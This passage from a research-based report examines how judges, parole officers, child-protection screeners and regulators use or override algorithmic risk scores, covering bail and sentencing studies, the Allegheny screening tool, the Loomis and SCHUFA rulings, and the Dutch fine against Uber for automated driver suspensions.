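This suggests automating only the decisions at those extremes. Rambachan estimated that doing so for the judges who failed the test would not worsen results and could improve them by up to 20%, on a measure that combines missed court dates with detention. Automating all of those judges' decisions could make results up to 25% worse, depending on how much weight society gives to missed court dates and to detention. Both figures describe the worst outcome consistent with the data, so full automation might do better. A court still has some reason to be more cautious about overruling its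 judges on middling cases than on extreme ones.

### Sixty-two bail judges and their overrides

The New York studies compared judges with models the judges had never seen. Angelova and colleagues studied judges in a large mid-Atlantic US city who were shown a tool's scores and recommendation. The data covered 37,855 cases and 62 judges from October 2016 to March 2020. The tool scored each defendant from 1 to 6 on the risk of missing court and on the risk of a new arrest, and recommended detention for anyone who scored 6 on the risk of a new arrest. Judges overrode 12% of its recommendations to release and 54% of its recommendations to detain.

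The law in this city told judges to consider only the risk that a defendant would miss court or commit a new crime, so competing goals complicate the comparison much less. Because a judge could still be stricter or more lenient than the tool, the researchers compared each judge with the tool at the same release rate. For a judge who released 75% of defendants, they estimated what would have happened if the court had released the 75% with the lowest scores.

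That estimate has to include people the judges jailed. For all defendants below a given score, the researchers plotted each judge's release rate against the share of those released who then got into trouble. They drew a line through the points and extended it to a release rate of 100%. Since every judge saw similar defendants, the end of the line estimates the share who would get into trouble if the court released everyone below that score.

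The tool recommended releasing 84.5% of defendants, with a misconduct rate of 13.8% based on the line. A hypothetical judge might release the same share but choose less well, so that 16% of those released commit misconduct. About 135 of every 1,000 defendants would then commit misconduct, compared with about 117 under the tool.

On average, misconduct rates were 2.4 percentage points higher under the real judges than under the tool at the same release rate, with a standard error of 0.5. The researchers estimate that 90% of judges did worse than the tool and 10% did better. These shares are rough because there were only 62 judges, so 10% is about six people. With a standard error of 6.1 points, the share who did better could plausibly be anywhere from almost none to about a fifth.

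The researchers also estimate that 69% of judges did worse than a lottery that released the same number of people. The misconduct rate was 15.9% among people whom the judges released, and the researchers estimate that it would have been 14.7% if the court had released everyone. That would mean the judges had tended to jail the safer defendants. But the standard error is one percentage point for the 14.7% and 14 points for the 69%, so the evidence that most judges did worse than the lottery is much weaker than the evidence that most did worse than the tool.

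Luck alone does not explain the differences between judges. For 54 judges with enough cases, performance in the first half of a judge's caseload had a correlation of 0.64 with performance in the second half, after allowing for statistical noise. The main result held when the researchers counted only missed court dates, only new arrests or only violent arrests, and when they weighted each offence by its cost to society. A more sophisticated machine-learning model outperformed 95% of judges.

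This doesn't contradict the Dane County trial, where the judge may have outperformed the tool just by being more lenient. Comparing decisions at equal release rates removes that advantage.

### What the better judges did differently

To find out what set the better judges apart, Angelova and colleagues divided the 62 judges into "high-skill" and "low-skill" groups. They counted a judge as high-skill if the estimated chance that the judge did worse than the tool was below 90%, so the high-skill group probably includes some judges who didn't beat the tool.

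The two groups overrode the tool about equally often, at similar scores and for defendants with similar records. They did not differ clearly in years of experience, political party or legal training, but former police officers were about 25 percentage points less likely to be in the high-skill group.

The researchers then built a model of each group's usual decisions, based on the facts that the tool used. The two models performed about equally well, and both did slightly worse than the tool. The high-skill judges did better than the model of their own decisions, while the low-skill judges did worse than theirs. So the high-skill judges seem to have departed from their usual pattern in response to useful information, and the low-skill judges in response to noise.

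Every judge received a printed report containing some of that information. It included facts the tool ignored, such as the defendant's address and telephone number, a description of the charges, and any warning from the pretrial officer. Low-skill judges were much less willing than high-skill judges to release people who had no telephone number or lived out of state, although neither fact was a strong indicator of risk. They were more willing to release people with a warning from the officer, which did indicate risk.

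After a hearing for someone arrested for a serious violent offence while on release, low-skill judges also became less likely to release unrelated defendants. Their release rate fell by 5.6 percentage points over the next four shifts, while that of high-skill judges barely changed. The drop was concentrated among defendants the tool recommended releasing, and the people judges did release behaved no better than before.

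Twenty-eight of the judges answered a survey about how they decide whether to require money bail. High-skill judges reported putting more weight on mental health, drug and alcohol problems, and what the defendant could afford, while low-skill judges reported putting more weight on race. These answers fit the court data, but they come from very few people, and judges may describe their reasons inaccurately.

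The high-skill judges may have done better by helping defendants rather than by predicting their behavior more accurately. They were about 9 percentage points more likely than low-skill judges to impose drug or alcohol conditions and 13 points more likely to require supervision, while low-skill judges used money bail more. If treatment keeps some people out of trouble, judges who order it will see less misconduct among the defendants they release, even if they are no better at choosing whom to release. The study can't fully separate these explanations.

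Either way, much of the useful information didn't depend on meeting the defendant. These judges usually decided from the report before the hearing, and a better tool could use much of what the report contained. The hearings lasted less than five minutes by video link and the judges rarely asked questions, so the study provides little evidence of how well a judge could do after a proper conversation with the defendant.

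### Leniency to young offenders in Virginia

Judges at sentencing can also consider deterrence and blame. In the early 2000s, Virginia added a risk score to its sentencing guidelines for nonviolent felonies to try to keep many low-risk offenders out of prison. Stevenson and Doleac (2019), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, first tested whether the score influenced judges. They compared offenders just above and just below the cut-off for a recommendation against prison or jail. The two groups should otherwise be nearly identical. Those who just qualified for the recommendation were 6 percentage points less likely to be locked up, and their sentences were about 23% shorter.

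The score influenced sentencing, but judges followed fewer than half of the recommendations to spare someone prison or jail. Total incarceration for these offences stayed the same because judges gave longer sentences to people with high scores and shorter ones to people with low scores. This should have reduced reoffending if judges learned something new about risk from the score. The researchers found no robust evidence that reoffending fell, and judges appeared to use the score less over time.

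Age seems to explain part of this. Young people reoffend more, so the tool gave them higher scores, but courts have long treated youth as a reason for leniency. After Virginia introduced the score, young defendants' chance of incarceration rose by 4 percentage points relative to that of older defendants. In a simulation where judges always followed the recommendations, this relative increase was 15 points. The published version of the study (2024) concludes that always following the recommendations would have reduced incarceration overall but lengthened sentences for the young.

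An analyst who looked only at reoffending would count many of these overrides as errors. A judge could reply that a sentence is partly a punishment, and that a 19-year-old deserves less punishment. The statistics can show how many further crimes result from the leniency, but not whether young defendants deserve it.

Stevenson and Doleac expect judges to feel the same reluctance in bail cases, and argue that researchers such as Kleinberg and colleagues may therefore have overestimated how often judges predict badly. The worry is reasonable, but Angelova and colleagues partly answer it by repeating their analysis separately by defendants' age, race, level of education and charge. In every subgroup, at least 74% of judges still did worse than the tool. If leniency to the young were the main cause, the gap should have largely disappeared when young defendants were compared only with one another.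 Angelova and colleagues agree that their method would not suit sentencing, where a tool predicts only one of the things that judges may lawfully consider.

Judges may have goals that the researchers can't see, and these could still explain some of the bail result. For example, a judge might release a single parent despite a high risk because jail would hurt the children. The law in the mid-Atlantic city did not allow that reason, but the same decision might be a good one in a court that did.

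### Recommendations as cover for a decision

A recommendation can influence a judge even if the judge learns nothing about risk from it. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, the economist Alex Albright studied Kentucky, where bail judges received recommendations in some cases but not others. She found that a lenient recommendation raised lenient decisions by 30% to 40% in marginal cases. She argues that recommendations change the consequences judges face for their decisions. If a released defendant commits a serious crime, a judge who followed the recommendation can point to it.

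Something similar may have happened with Virginia's separate tool for sex offences. The state designed it only to permit longer sentences for high-risk offenders, but sentences fell overall. Several judges confirmed to Stevenson and Doleac that releasing the wrong person is worse for a judge than jailing the wrong one, and a low score may have protected judges who already wanted to be lenient. If so, judges sometimes follow a tool because it shields them from blame, and sometimes override it with a harsher sentence because they fear blame.

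Albright found that Kentucky judges overrode lenient recommendations more often for Black defendants than for white defendants with similar risk scores. In Virginia, judges were more likely to be lenient to white defendants with high scores than to Black defendants with the same scores. Researchers there found no statewide increase in racial disparities, but disparities did grow in the courts where the tool had the most influence.

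New York City shows the same pattern with a newer tool, which predicts whether people will return to court. Davis Vanguard's *Judges in NYC Overrule Pretrial Release Recommendations, Study Finds* (2025) reports that the tool recommended unconditional release for nearly 80% of people facing felony charges. Judges agreed in about half of the nonviolent cases and less than a third of the violent ones. The Data Collaborative for Justice's *Alignment with New York City's Pretrial Release Assessment* found that, among people charged with violent felonies whom the tool recommended releasing, judges set bail or ordered detention for 44% of Black, 39% of Hispanic and 29% of white defendants.

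The research centre attributes these gaps partly to double counting, which laboratory participants also did. Judges were less likely to follow a release recommendation if the person had an earlier conviction or no stable home, even though the tool had already taken both into account. This doesn't prove that each override was wrong, since a file may contain other reasons for concern, but a judge who counts the same conviction again is using information already included in the score.

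*Measuring Racial Discrimination in Bail Decisions* (Arnold, Dobbie and Hull, 2022) used quasi-random assignment to examine how much of the racial gap in New York's release rates reflects differences in risk. It estimated how often Black and white defendants would engage in misconduct if judges released them all, then compared release rates for people with the same potential for misconduct. About two-thirds of the gap remained, so judges' concern about misconduct can't explain most of it.

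### Parole officers who increase supervision

Parole officers in Georgia sometimes override a score when deciding how closely to supervise someone after prison. A tool scores each person from 1 to 10 and recommends standard supervision for scores up to 5, high supervision for 6 to 8, and specialised supervision for 9 or 10. In *Striking a Balance*, Assamidanov and Powell (2023) studied 8,352 people with scores near the cut-offs who left prison on parole between 2013 and 2015. Officers chose more supervision than the tool recommended for 1,254 of them and less for 941.

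| Officer's decision | People | Arrested again within three years |
|---|---|---|
| Followed the recommendation | 6,157 | 62% |
| More supervision | 1,254 | 55% |
| Less supervision | 941 | 63% |

These raw rates don't measure the effect of the overrides, because the groups differed. For example, people who got extra supervision were older on average and had fewer earlier arrests for drug offences, but more convictions for violence. Assamidanov and Powell therefore treat the assignment of officers to parolees as random and compare outcomes under officers with different override habits. They conclude that supervising people more than the tool recommended reduced reoffending, while supervising them less had no significant effect.

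The Georgia and bail findings measure different things, although the Georgia result looks more favourable to human judgement. Bail judges' overrides did badly because the judges chose the wrong people to release. In Georgia, an override also changed how the state treated the person afterwards. If closer supervision helps nearly everyone near a cut-off, the state could get the same benefit by lowering the cut-off. To show that officers had picked well, a study would need to find that extra supervision helped the people they chose more than it would have helped similar people they passed over.

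If officers can supervise some people less without a detectable rise in arrests, they have more time for everyone else. But with only 941 cases, there could be a small rise that isn't statistically significant.

### How far simple rules describe judges

If a judge's decisions follow a simple rule based on recorded facts, the judge is probably adding little that a formula couldn't. In *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?*, Manchanda, Chen and colleagues (2026) looked for such rules in 22,361 bail decisions by 21 magistrates in Harris County, Texas. They fitted small *decision trees*, short series of yes-or-no questions such as whether the defendant is under 25 or has a pending case.

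For each magistrate, many decision trees fitted about equally well. A decision counted as "unexplainable" if every one of these trees failed to predict it. The share of unexplainable decisions ranged from 2% to 33% across magistrates. With those cases set aside, a small tree matched at least 85% of decisions for 17 of the 21 magistrates.

The trees' accuracy is less impressive than it sounds, because magistrates refused release without cash bail in 82.5% of all cases, so always predicting refusal would be right 82.5% of the time. Removing the cases that no tree could explain also makes the remaining ones look more orderly. The comparison between magistrates is more informative, because it shows that defendants faced a different rule depending on who was on duty. When the researchers matched similar cases, a magistrate reached the same result as in their own earlier case about 76% of the time,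 but two different magistrates agreed only about 55% of the time. One pair disagreed in 94% of cases involving people aged 24 or younger.

If magistrates use information that isn't in the database, it should show up in the decisions the data can't explain. The researchers read the hearing records and police paperwork for a sample of these decisions and found a reason for each. Some entries in the database were wrong. Some defendants had charges in other counties, which the database didn't include. In other cases, the magistrate had mentioned a detail about the person or the incident that had no field in the data. The study didn't track what defendants did afterwards, so it can't show that these departures were wise. The reasons found also may not be the real ones, since someone who searches a file to explain a surprising decision will usually find something.

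The paperwork helped explain some decisions that seemed reckless from the database alone. Magistrates sometimes released people without cash bail even though immigration authorities had asked the jail to hold them. The paperwork suggested that the magistrates expected those authorities to take custody, so cash bail would have made little difference.

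## What case records and fieldwork show in child-protection offices

In Harris County, researchers could only infer the magistrates' reasons from the records, but some child-protection offices have let researchers watch staff at work and record their meetings. Case records from one county suggest that staff often departed from scores that were wrong. The fieldwork suggests less flattering reasons for some departures, and shows staff using a lot of judgement where nobody records a decision.

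### The Allegheny Family Screening Tool

Allegheny County in Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh, has used the Allegheny Family Screening Tool since August 2016 to help staff decide which reports of suspected maltreatment to investigate. The reports come from teachers, doctors, police officers, relatives and others. Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan explain in *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems* (2026) that the county must investigate any report alleging abuse as state law defines it, but can choose whether to investigate the others. These mostly allege neglect and made up 85% of the reports in their study.

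A screener reads each of these discretionary reports and can look up the family in a county database that covers child protection, courts, jail and other services. The screener then runs the tool, which estimates each child's chance of being removed from the home by court order within two years if the county investigates. The tool does not use race as an input. It converts each estimate into a score from 1 to 20, and the screener sees only the highest score in the household. A supervisor reviews the screener's recommendation. The investigators who later visit the family don't see the score.

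| Household | What the screener sees | Going against the recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| A score above 17 and a child aged 16 or under | A "high risk" notice without a number; the default is to investigate | A supervisor must explicitly approve |
| Scores below 11 and no child under 12 | A "low risk" notice without a number; the recommendation is not to investigate | No approval needed |
| Any other | The number, with no recommendation | Does not apply |

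The exact cut-offs have changed over the years. The approval rule makes it harder to leave a high-risk family alone than to investigate a low-risk one. This makes sense if the county thinks missing a child in danger is worse than making a needless visit.

The Allegheny County Department of Human Services describes the score on its page *Allegheny Family Screening Tool* as the likelihood that a child will experience harm within two years. In a 2024 document, the department said more exactly that the tool predicts court-ordered removal. A child may suffer harm that no official discovers, and so may never be removed. If courts removed children from poor families more readily than from richer families in the same danger, the tool would tend to give the poor families higher scores.

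According to the county's page, the tool is currently in use. When Rittenhouse and colleagues wrote in 2026, the latest version was the third, from 2019. PMC Intelligence Desk (2026), in *The Number That Knocks*, a newsletter critical of such tools, reports that a federal inquiry into possible disability discrimination had been open since 2022 and had published no findings.

### A fault that displayed the wrong scores

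After the tool's launch, a software fault sometimes made database queries return zero. The tool could score a family with several earlier reports as if it had none, and the screener would see that wrong score. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, compared the scores screeners saw with scores recalculated from corrected data. The two were usually the same or close, but sometimes far apart.

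The fault was in effect an experiment that researchers could not ethically have run. Suppose two families both have a displayed score of 12. That score is correct for the first family, but the second should have an 18 and the tool has missed its history. Screeners who relied only on the score would investigate families like these equally often, while screeners who also used other information would investigate families like the second more often.

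Screeners in Allegheny County used information other than the displayed score. When that score was between 11 and 15, they sent investigators to almost 60% of the families whose correct score was higher, and to about 30% of the rest. Under an early version of the high-risk rule, the tool also labelled some reports "mandatory", and screeners needed a supervisor's approval to dismiss them. Screeners chose to investigate 66% of all reports with this label, but only 57% of those labelled by mistake.

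The investigations suggest that many of these departures were sensible. Among investigated families with a displayed score of 11 to 15, the county offered services to more than half of those whose score was too low, compared with 15% of the others. The investigators hadn't seen the scores, so they weren't just following them. But the figures cover only families whom screeners chose to investigate.

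Screeners were worse at catching scores that were too high. They treated the affected families much like others with the same displayed score, except among the highest scores. In a longer analysis with the same main title, Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova also found slight automation bias when a screener needed approval to dismiss a report.

The study can't show how the screeners recognised the wrong scores, or whether they did. They may have read the correct history in the database, which the fault did not affect, or heard something alarming in the call. But a screener who forms a view of the family and gives the score little weight will depart from wrong scores more often than from right ones, even without suspecting an error. A few recalculated scores may reflect facts that emerged after the decision, such as a new suspect, though De-Arteaga and colleagues doubt that this mattered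 much.

The screeners weren't simply ignoring the tool. They investigated about 45% of discretionary reports both before and after it arrived, but among reports that should have had the mandatory label, the share they investigated rose from 58% to 71%. This share was about the same whatever score was on the screen, even when the score for removal was more than 12 points too low, so the scores can't be the whole reason for the rise. Perhaps having a tool made screeners read family histories more carefully, but this is a guess.

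This is good evidence that people can protect families from a faulty tool if they have their own access to the facts. It is weaker evidence that people know things a tool couldn't, because the missing history was in the county's database. De-Arteaga and colleagues point out that these screeners had learned the job without a score, and new staff who have always worked with one might check less. Displaying the tool's inputs might have helped screeners spot the false zeros, or it might have persuaded them that they didn't need to open the database.

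### Racial gaps with and without the screeners

About half of the reports in Allegheny County involve a Black child, although only 13.5% of its residents are Black. In 2022 Hao-Fei Cheng and colleagues compared the screeners' decisions with those the county would have made by following the tool alone. The gap between the shares of Black and white children investigated was 9 percentage points under the screeners' decisions and would have been 20 points under the tool. *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"* (Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues, 2022) repeated the comparison after the county sent the team better data.

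| Who decides | Black children investigated | White children investigated | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool alone, original data | 71.0% | 51.0% | 20.0 |
| Screeners with the tool, original data | 61.8% | 52.8% | 9.0 |
| Tool alone, better data | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 |
| Screeners with the tool, better data | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 |
| Screeners before the tool, better data | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 |

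The rows for the tool alone describe an imaginary county that investigates every child the tool rates as high risk and nobody else. With the better data, that county would investigate about 59% of these children, while the real screeners investigated about 47%. The comparison is not quite fair because the gap depends partly on how many children a county investigates, but this probably doesn't explain the whole difference. A much stricter county that investigated only children with the mandatory label would still have a gap of 11.7 points.

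The last row suggests another reading of the result, that the screeners may have gone on deciding much as before. Their gap was 7.8 points before they had the tool and 7.1 points afterwards, so they needn't have noticed a bias in the tool and corrected it. They disagreed with the scores about a third of the time, according to an Associated Press report on the research, published by the Pulitzer Center.

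A smaller gap also doesn't show by itself that the decisions were better. If following a tool would mean investigating 60 of 100 Black children and 50 of 100 white children, screeners could close the gap by not investigating ten of those 60 Black children. This would spare the families an intrusive visit if the ten children were safe, but leave the children without help if they were going hungry. The gap is zero in both cases, so researchers have to find out what happened to the children.

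Cheng's team checked the decisions against the outcomes that the tool predicts. With the original data, the tool was right for 51.0% of children and the screeners for 46.5%. With the better data, the screeners were right for 50.4% and the tool for 48.4%. Stapleton and colleagues no longer think their analysis can show which was more accurate. An investigation can affect whether a child goes into care, and the screeners weren't trying to predict the outcomes that the tool predicts.

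Rittenhouse and colleagues studied how the racial gap in investigations changed when screeners started using the tool. They call the comparison with a county that has no screeners "purely theoretical", because nobody designed the tool to work alone. Two of the three researchers helped to build the tool, so they have an interest in the result. Before the tool arrived, the share of reports that screeners sent investigators to look into was 10.9 percentage points higher for Black children than for white children. The gap shrank by 3.3 points after the tool arrived, and by 6.0 points among high-risk reports.

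That conflicts with the nearly unchanged gap in the table, and Fogliato and colleagues also found no effect on disparities. The studies differ in ways that could matter. Rittenhouse and colleagues counted reports instead of children and covered 2010 to 2019, while the table covers 2015 to 2018. Their yearly estimates also show the overall gap narrowing when the tool was introduced and then widening again, although the improvement lasted among high-risk reports.

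They also found that reports that screeners dismissed, but that preceded a foster placement within six months, fell from 3.0% to 2.7% of reports involving Black children and from 1.5% to 1.2% of those involving white children. Investigations that confirmed no allegation also became less common in both groups. So narrowing the gap doesn't seem to have harmed the children, but a before-and-after comparison can't rule out other causes. The randomised trial by Grimon and Mills, which has a stronger design, also found signs of a narrower gap.

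### When a team disagrees with the score

Case records lack the conversation before the decision. Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026) studied these conversations in *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, using transcripts from Douglas County, Colorado, in which teams of caseworkers discussed 207 reports for about 12 minutes each. The county randomly chose which teams could see a risk score from 1 to 20. Those teams were instructed to discuss the report and reach a view first, then open the score and take it into account.

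A score that matched the team's own assessment usually ended the discussion, and the researchers never saw a team question one. Teams found middling scores useless, and one caseworker called a 12 "a very neutral number". The screen also showed the percentage of children with each score who went into care. These percentages could have helped a team decide how much risk justified a visit, but nobody discussed them.

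When a score contradicted a team's judgement, caseworkers usually looked for a fault in the tool. A high score changed only two decisions. In one, a team had decided to dismiss a report of physical abuse that lacked important details, but a score of 16 made them take the child's cuts more seriously. In the other, a score of 20 prompted a team to alert colleagues who were already looking into an earlier report about the same child.

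Some of the faults that caseworkers found were real. The tool didn't use the new report, so it couldn't take account of a recent injury or a divorce that had started a parent drinking. One team dismissed a report with a score of 19 because the worrying entries were old and the agency had already investigated them. But caseworkers also wrongly expected a parent's criminal record to raise the score, when the tool didn't use parents' criminal records. A team that questions only the scores it disagrees with will find both real and imaginary exceptions, and these teams had no routine way to tell them apart.

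The caseworkers weren't hostile to the tool, and some enjoyed guessing the score before they opened it. *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (Saxena and Guha, 2023) describes research that found a similar game in Allegheny County, where screeners had little information about how their tool worked and tried to learn about it together.

Teams in Douglas County reached a view before they saw the score, which may have limited its influence. This order protects a team's judgement from the score, but people who have committed to a view may be slow to change their minds. The tool was also new, and few of the caseworkers understood it well, so the transcripts can't show how much the order mattered.

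A technical limitation in another county, a large one in the western United States, gives a better idea of how much a score changes decisions. Screening teams there could see a risk score in morning sessions but not in afternoon ones. Haim and Vaithianathan (2026), in *Predictive Algorithms in the Frontlines of the Administrative State*, compared the sessions using about 130,000 observations from 2020 to 2023. Access to the score made teams somewhat less likely to investigate low-risk reports and had no such effect on higher-risk ones. The effects were small and faded over time, so a study of a tool's first few months could overestimate its influence.

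### Feeding and repairing the system

The Allegheny and Douglas County tools take most of their inputs from existing records. Other systems depend on what a caseworker enters about the family, so the caseworker's judgement affects the score before anyone reads it. In a two-year ethnography of an American child-welfare agency, Saxena and Guha studied caseworkers who collected information about families and fed it to several algorithms. When the algorithms disrupted the agency's procedures or made decisions inconsistent, the caseworkers did extra work to get cases back on track. The researchers call this *repair work*, and the caseworkers got no extra time for it. One simple tool led to better outcomes for families, but the agency had to invest a lot in the conditions for using it properly.

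Saxena, Repaci and colleagues (2022), in *How to Train a (Bad) Algorithmic Caseworker*, compared scores from a risk assessment called WARM with notes by the caseworkers who had used it, and found significant discrepancies between the scores and the risks described in the notes. The comparison doesn't show which was wrong. The assessment form may have had no good category for some families, or the caseworkers may have exaggerated the risks in their notes.

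Caseworkers might also choose their answers to get a particular score. Suppose a family needs help with childcare that the agency offers only to high-risk families. A caseworker who can't override the score could pick the more serious of two defensible answers on the form. The family would get help, and the records would show no override. But anyone who later trained a model on those forms would be using a higher level of risk than the caseworker believed was right.

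Swedish social workers also adjusted, supplemented or bypassed digital routines that were unclear or put a client at risk. Carlsson, Hjärpe and Svensson report this in *Doing Ethics Work in Digitalised Welfare* (2026), which draws on 45 interviews and about 200 hours of shadowing social workers in child and family services and economic assistance. The study covers digital systems in general, not just risk scores.

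In an invented case, a social worker learns that a client's violent partner reads the client's post, but the system sends every decision by letter and has no field for this problem. The social worker could delay the letter by changing a date, add a warning in a field meant for something else, or skip the letter and telephone. Seeing the danger in an ordinary letter takes attunement, and none of these responses would look like an override in the records. Carlsson and colleagues conclude that digital systems change when and how social workers use ethical judgement, but don't replace it.

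A companion article, *Making digital welfare work* (2026), calls this kind of activity *digital compensatory work*. Earlier research mostly described frontline staff as resisting or adapting to new technology, whereas these professionals were helping to keep it going. Managers who see few complaints and overrides may therefore think a system works well even though their staff are making up for its gaps.

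Fieldwork like this is good for showing how workarounds happen, but it can't show how common they are elsewhere or whether they leave clients better off overall. A workaround that protects one client may be unfair to another whose social worker is less observant or less willing to bend a rule. Researchers can compare how different clients fare with overrides, but they can't do this for workarounds because most are never recorded.

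### Discretion that moves to supervisors and designers

A score can shift discretion towards the forms that frontline staff fill in, and it can also shift discretion away from those staff. One team in Douglas County worried that, because of the score, a supervisor would reverse its decision to dismiss a report. In that situation, the score can influence the decision even if nobody on the team finds it persuasive.

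Designers also make choices that no screener can change. Marissa Gerchick and colleagues, whose research on the Allegheny tool Saxena and Guha summarise, argue that such choices amount to policy made without democratic oversight. For example, the tool assigns a whole household the highest score of any child in it. If three young children have scores of 7, 9 and 18, the screener sees a high-risk notice and needs approval to dismiss the report. If the designers had used the average, about 11, the screener would have seen a number and no recommendation. Using the highest score may well be right, since one child in danger is reason enough for a visit, but it makes larger families more likely to trigger the notice.

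A model can also determine which families a caseworker hears about. Ratner and Schrøder, in *Ethical Plateaus in Danish Child Protection Services*, studied all four Danish attempts to build child-protection models between 2017 and 2022. The municipality of Gladsaxe planned to combine data such as parents' unemployment and missed dental appointments to find families before anyone had reported a problem. A caseworker would then have offered them voluntary help. The municipality presented it as an ethical advantage that staff would see only the families the model picked out, but this would also have left caseworkers with no way to notice a family the model had missed.

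None of the four Danish models went fully into use. The Gladsaxe plan and one other became public controversies, and critics objected to the surveillance of families. Over the six years, the developers gave their models less and less power over decisions.

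## Court rulings and official inquiries into nominal human review

The Danish critics objected to systems that never went fully into use. When an institution uses such a system, people who think they were treated wrongly can sue or complain to a regulator, and the institution often answers that a person made the final decision. Judges and regulators then have to find out whether anyone looked at the case and whether that person could have decided differently.

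### A risk score at sentencing

Prosecutors in La Crosse, Wisconsin, believed that Eric Loomis had driven the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it and pleaded guilty only to trying to flee a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. The presentence report put him at high risk on all three COMPAS risk scales. It also warned that the scores were not meant to determine whether someone goes to prison or for how long. The prosecutor cited them anyway, and the judge ruled out probation because of the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's history and the risk scores. Loomis got six years in prison and five more under supervision.

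When Loomis asked for a new sentencing hearing, the judge replied that COMPAS had only corroborated other findings and that the sentence would have been the same without it. The Wisconsin Supreme Court, in *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), let the sentence stand. It held that a score may help a judge decide whether to keep a low-risk offender out of prison, whether someone can live safely under supervision, and on what conditions, but that it "cannot be determinative". It also required presentence reports with COMPAS scores to carry four warnings:

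- The company that makes the tool keeps its formula secret.
- Nobody had yet checked the tool on Wisconsin's population.
- Some studies had raised the question of whether it rates too many minority offenders as high risk.
- Such tools need constant monitoring as populations change.

Loomis had also argued that a score based on group data denied him an individualized sentence. The court answered that judges had discretion to disregard a score that didn't fit the person, as corrections staff did. Wisconsin's corrections department expected its staff to disagree with about 10% of scores.

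The word "determinative" is ambiguous. If a judge who is leaning slightly towards probation sees a high score and chooses prison, the score changed the sentence but was only one of the judge's reasons. The court seems to have banned only sentences that rest on the score alone, since it stressed that independent factors supported this defendant's sentence. Green sees a contradiction in the ruling. The court praised risk scores for helping judges but was reassured that this score had changed nothing, and a score that never changes a sentence can't improve any. The ruling is consistent if a score may decide close cases as long as it is never the only reason, but then the ruling gives little protection to defendants in those cases.

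In *State v. Eric L. Loomis*, two justices who agreed with the result wrote separately about the limits on a judge's use of a score. Chief Justice Roggensack wrote that a court may consider a score but not rely on it. Justice Abrahamson wanted the sentencing court to set out a meaningful process of reasoning on the record. The law professor Christopher Slobogin doubted that such limits would work, pointing out in ProPublica's *State High Court Rules On Crime Predictor* that a high score will make a minimum sentence much less likely, other things being equal.

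A written explanation lets an appeal court see whether the judge considered anything besides the score. It can't show what the judge would have done without the score, which even the judge may not know. In Dane County, researchers could measure the PSA's influence because the same judge had decided hundreds of similar cases without it, whereas an appeal court usually has only one case.

### When the score is already the decision

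In Europe, disputes about human review usually arise under Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. The article gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. There are exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or made with the person's explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person must at least be able to get a human to intervene, give their side and contest the decision.

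Because of the word "solely", an institution can try to avoid the rule by adding a person at the end of the process. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) limited this workaround in a German case, *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023). A lender had turned down a woman, named only as OQ, after the credit agency SCHUFA supplied negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA to tell her what it knew about her and to delete entries she considered wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and roughly how it calculates scores, but refused to disclose the factors and their weights, which it called trade secrets. It added that its customers, the lenders, made the actual decisions.

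The German court that referred the case had found that banks almost always refuse a loan when the score is too low. On that basis, the CJEU held that calculating the score can itself be the automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, SCHUFA wouldn't have owed OQ an explanation, because it would have made no decision, and the lender couldn't have given her one, because it didn't know how SCHUFA had reached the score. The CJEU left it to the German court to decide whether German law validly authorised the scoring.

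In *Loomis*, the court relied on the sentencing judge's own account of one case. The CJEU looked at what usually happens after a low score, which is better evidence of whether people ever disagree with the score. After its ruling, a bank could no longer shield a credit agency from the rules on automated decisions just by having an employee sign each refusal.

Frequent agreement between scores and decisions doesn't prove that the scores caused the decisions. The Dane County judge agreed with about 70% of the PSA's recommendations without seeing them. Suppose a bank refuses 97 of 100 applicants with low scores, and its loan officers would have refused 90 of them after reading only their bank statements. The score then changed seven decisions, although the 97% refusal rate suggests that the officers had little influence. The CJEU didn't have to examine this because it takes the facts from the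 national court. It also named no percentage at which reliance becomes strong. Verfassungsblog (2023), a site for legal commentary, notes that a credit score did not obviously count as a decision, and that the answer depended on the German court's description of how lenders behave.

### Uber's automatic suspensions

In August 2026, the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000 after concluding that nobody at the company had reviewed certain decisions about drivers. According to PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (2026), Uber's software suspended drivers between 2018 and 2022 when it flagged possible fraud or when their customer ratings fell too low. Drivers whose ratings stayed low lost their accounts permanently. The authority also found that Uber had not told drivers enough about these automatic decisions.

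The case began in France, where a human rights organisation complained on behalf of more than 170 drivers. In *Automated decisions* (2026), the French data protection regulator, CNIL, describes a "complete absence of human intervention" in the suspensions.

Uber has appealed and disputes some of the facts. According to Reuters' *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*, Uber says that suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief, that it never automated a permanent deactivation, and that drivers could dispute a suspension. Uber also considers the fine disproportionate, because it deactivated only 126 drivers in Europe for low ratings in 2021. That figure leaves out temporary suspensions and the other years. The size of the fine doesn't indicate how many drivers lost income, because the authority calculated it as a fraction of Uber's turnover.

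A chance to dispute a suspension protects a driver less than a human review beforehand. Uber's software could flag a driver for possible fraud when the driver seemed to have taken an unnecessary detour. A driver who had gone round a closed road could easily explain this, but would earn nothing through Uber until somebody read the explanation. The authority's deputy chair, Monique Verdier, said that a person should have looked at these decisions first.

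Under draft guidance the authority had already published in 2025, a reviewer must have real power to overrule the software and must use it when there is good reason to. In November 2025, however, the European Commission proposed turning Article 22 from an individual right into a list of conditions under which companies may automate decisions. A company could then automate a decision even if a human could have made it. PPC Land comments that the analysis of Uber's conduct would have been different under that text.

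### Employers who thought their tools only gave support

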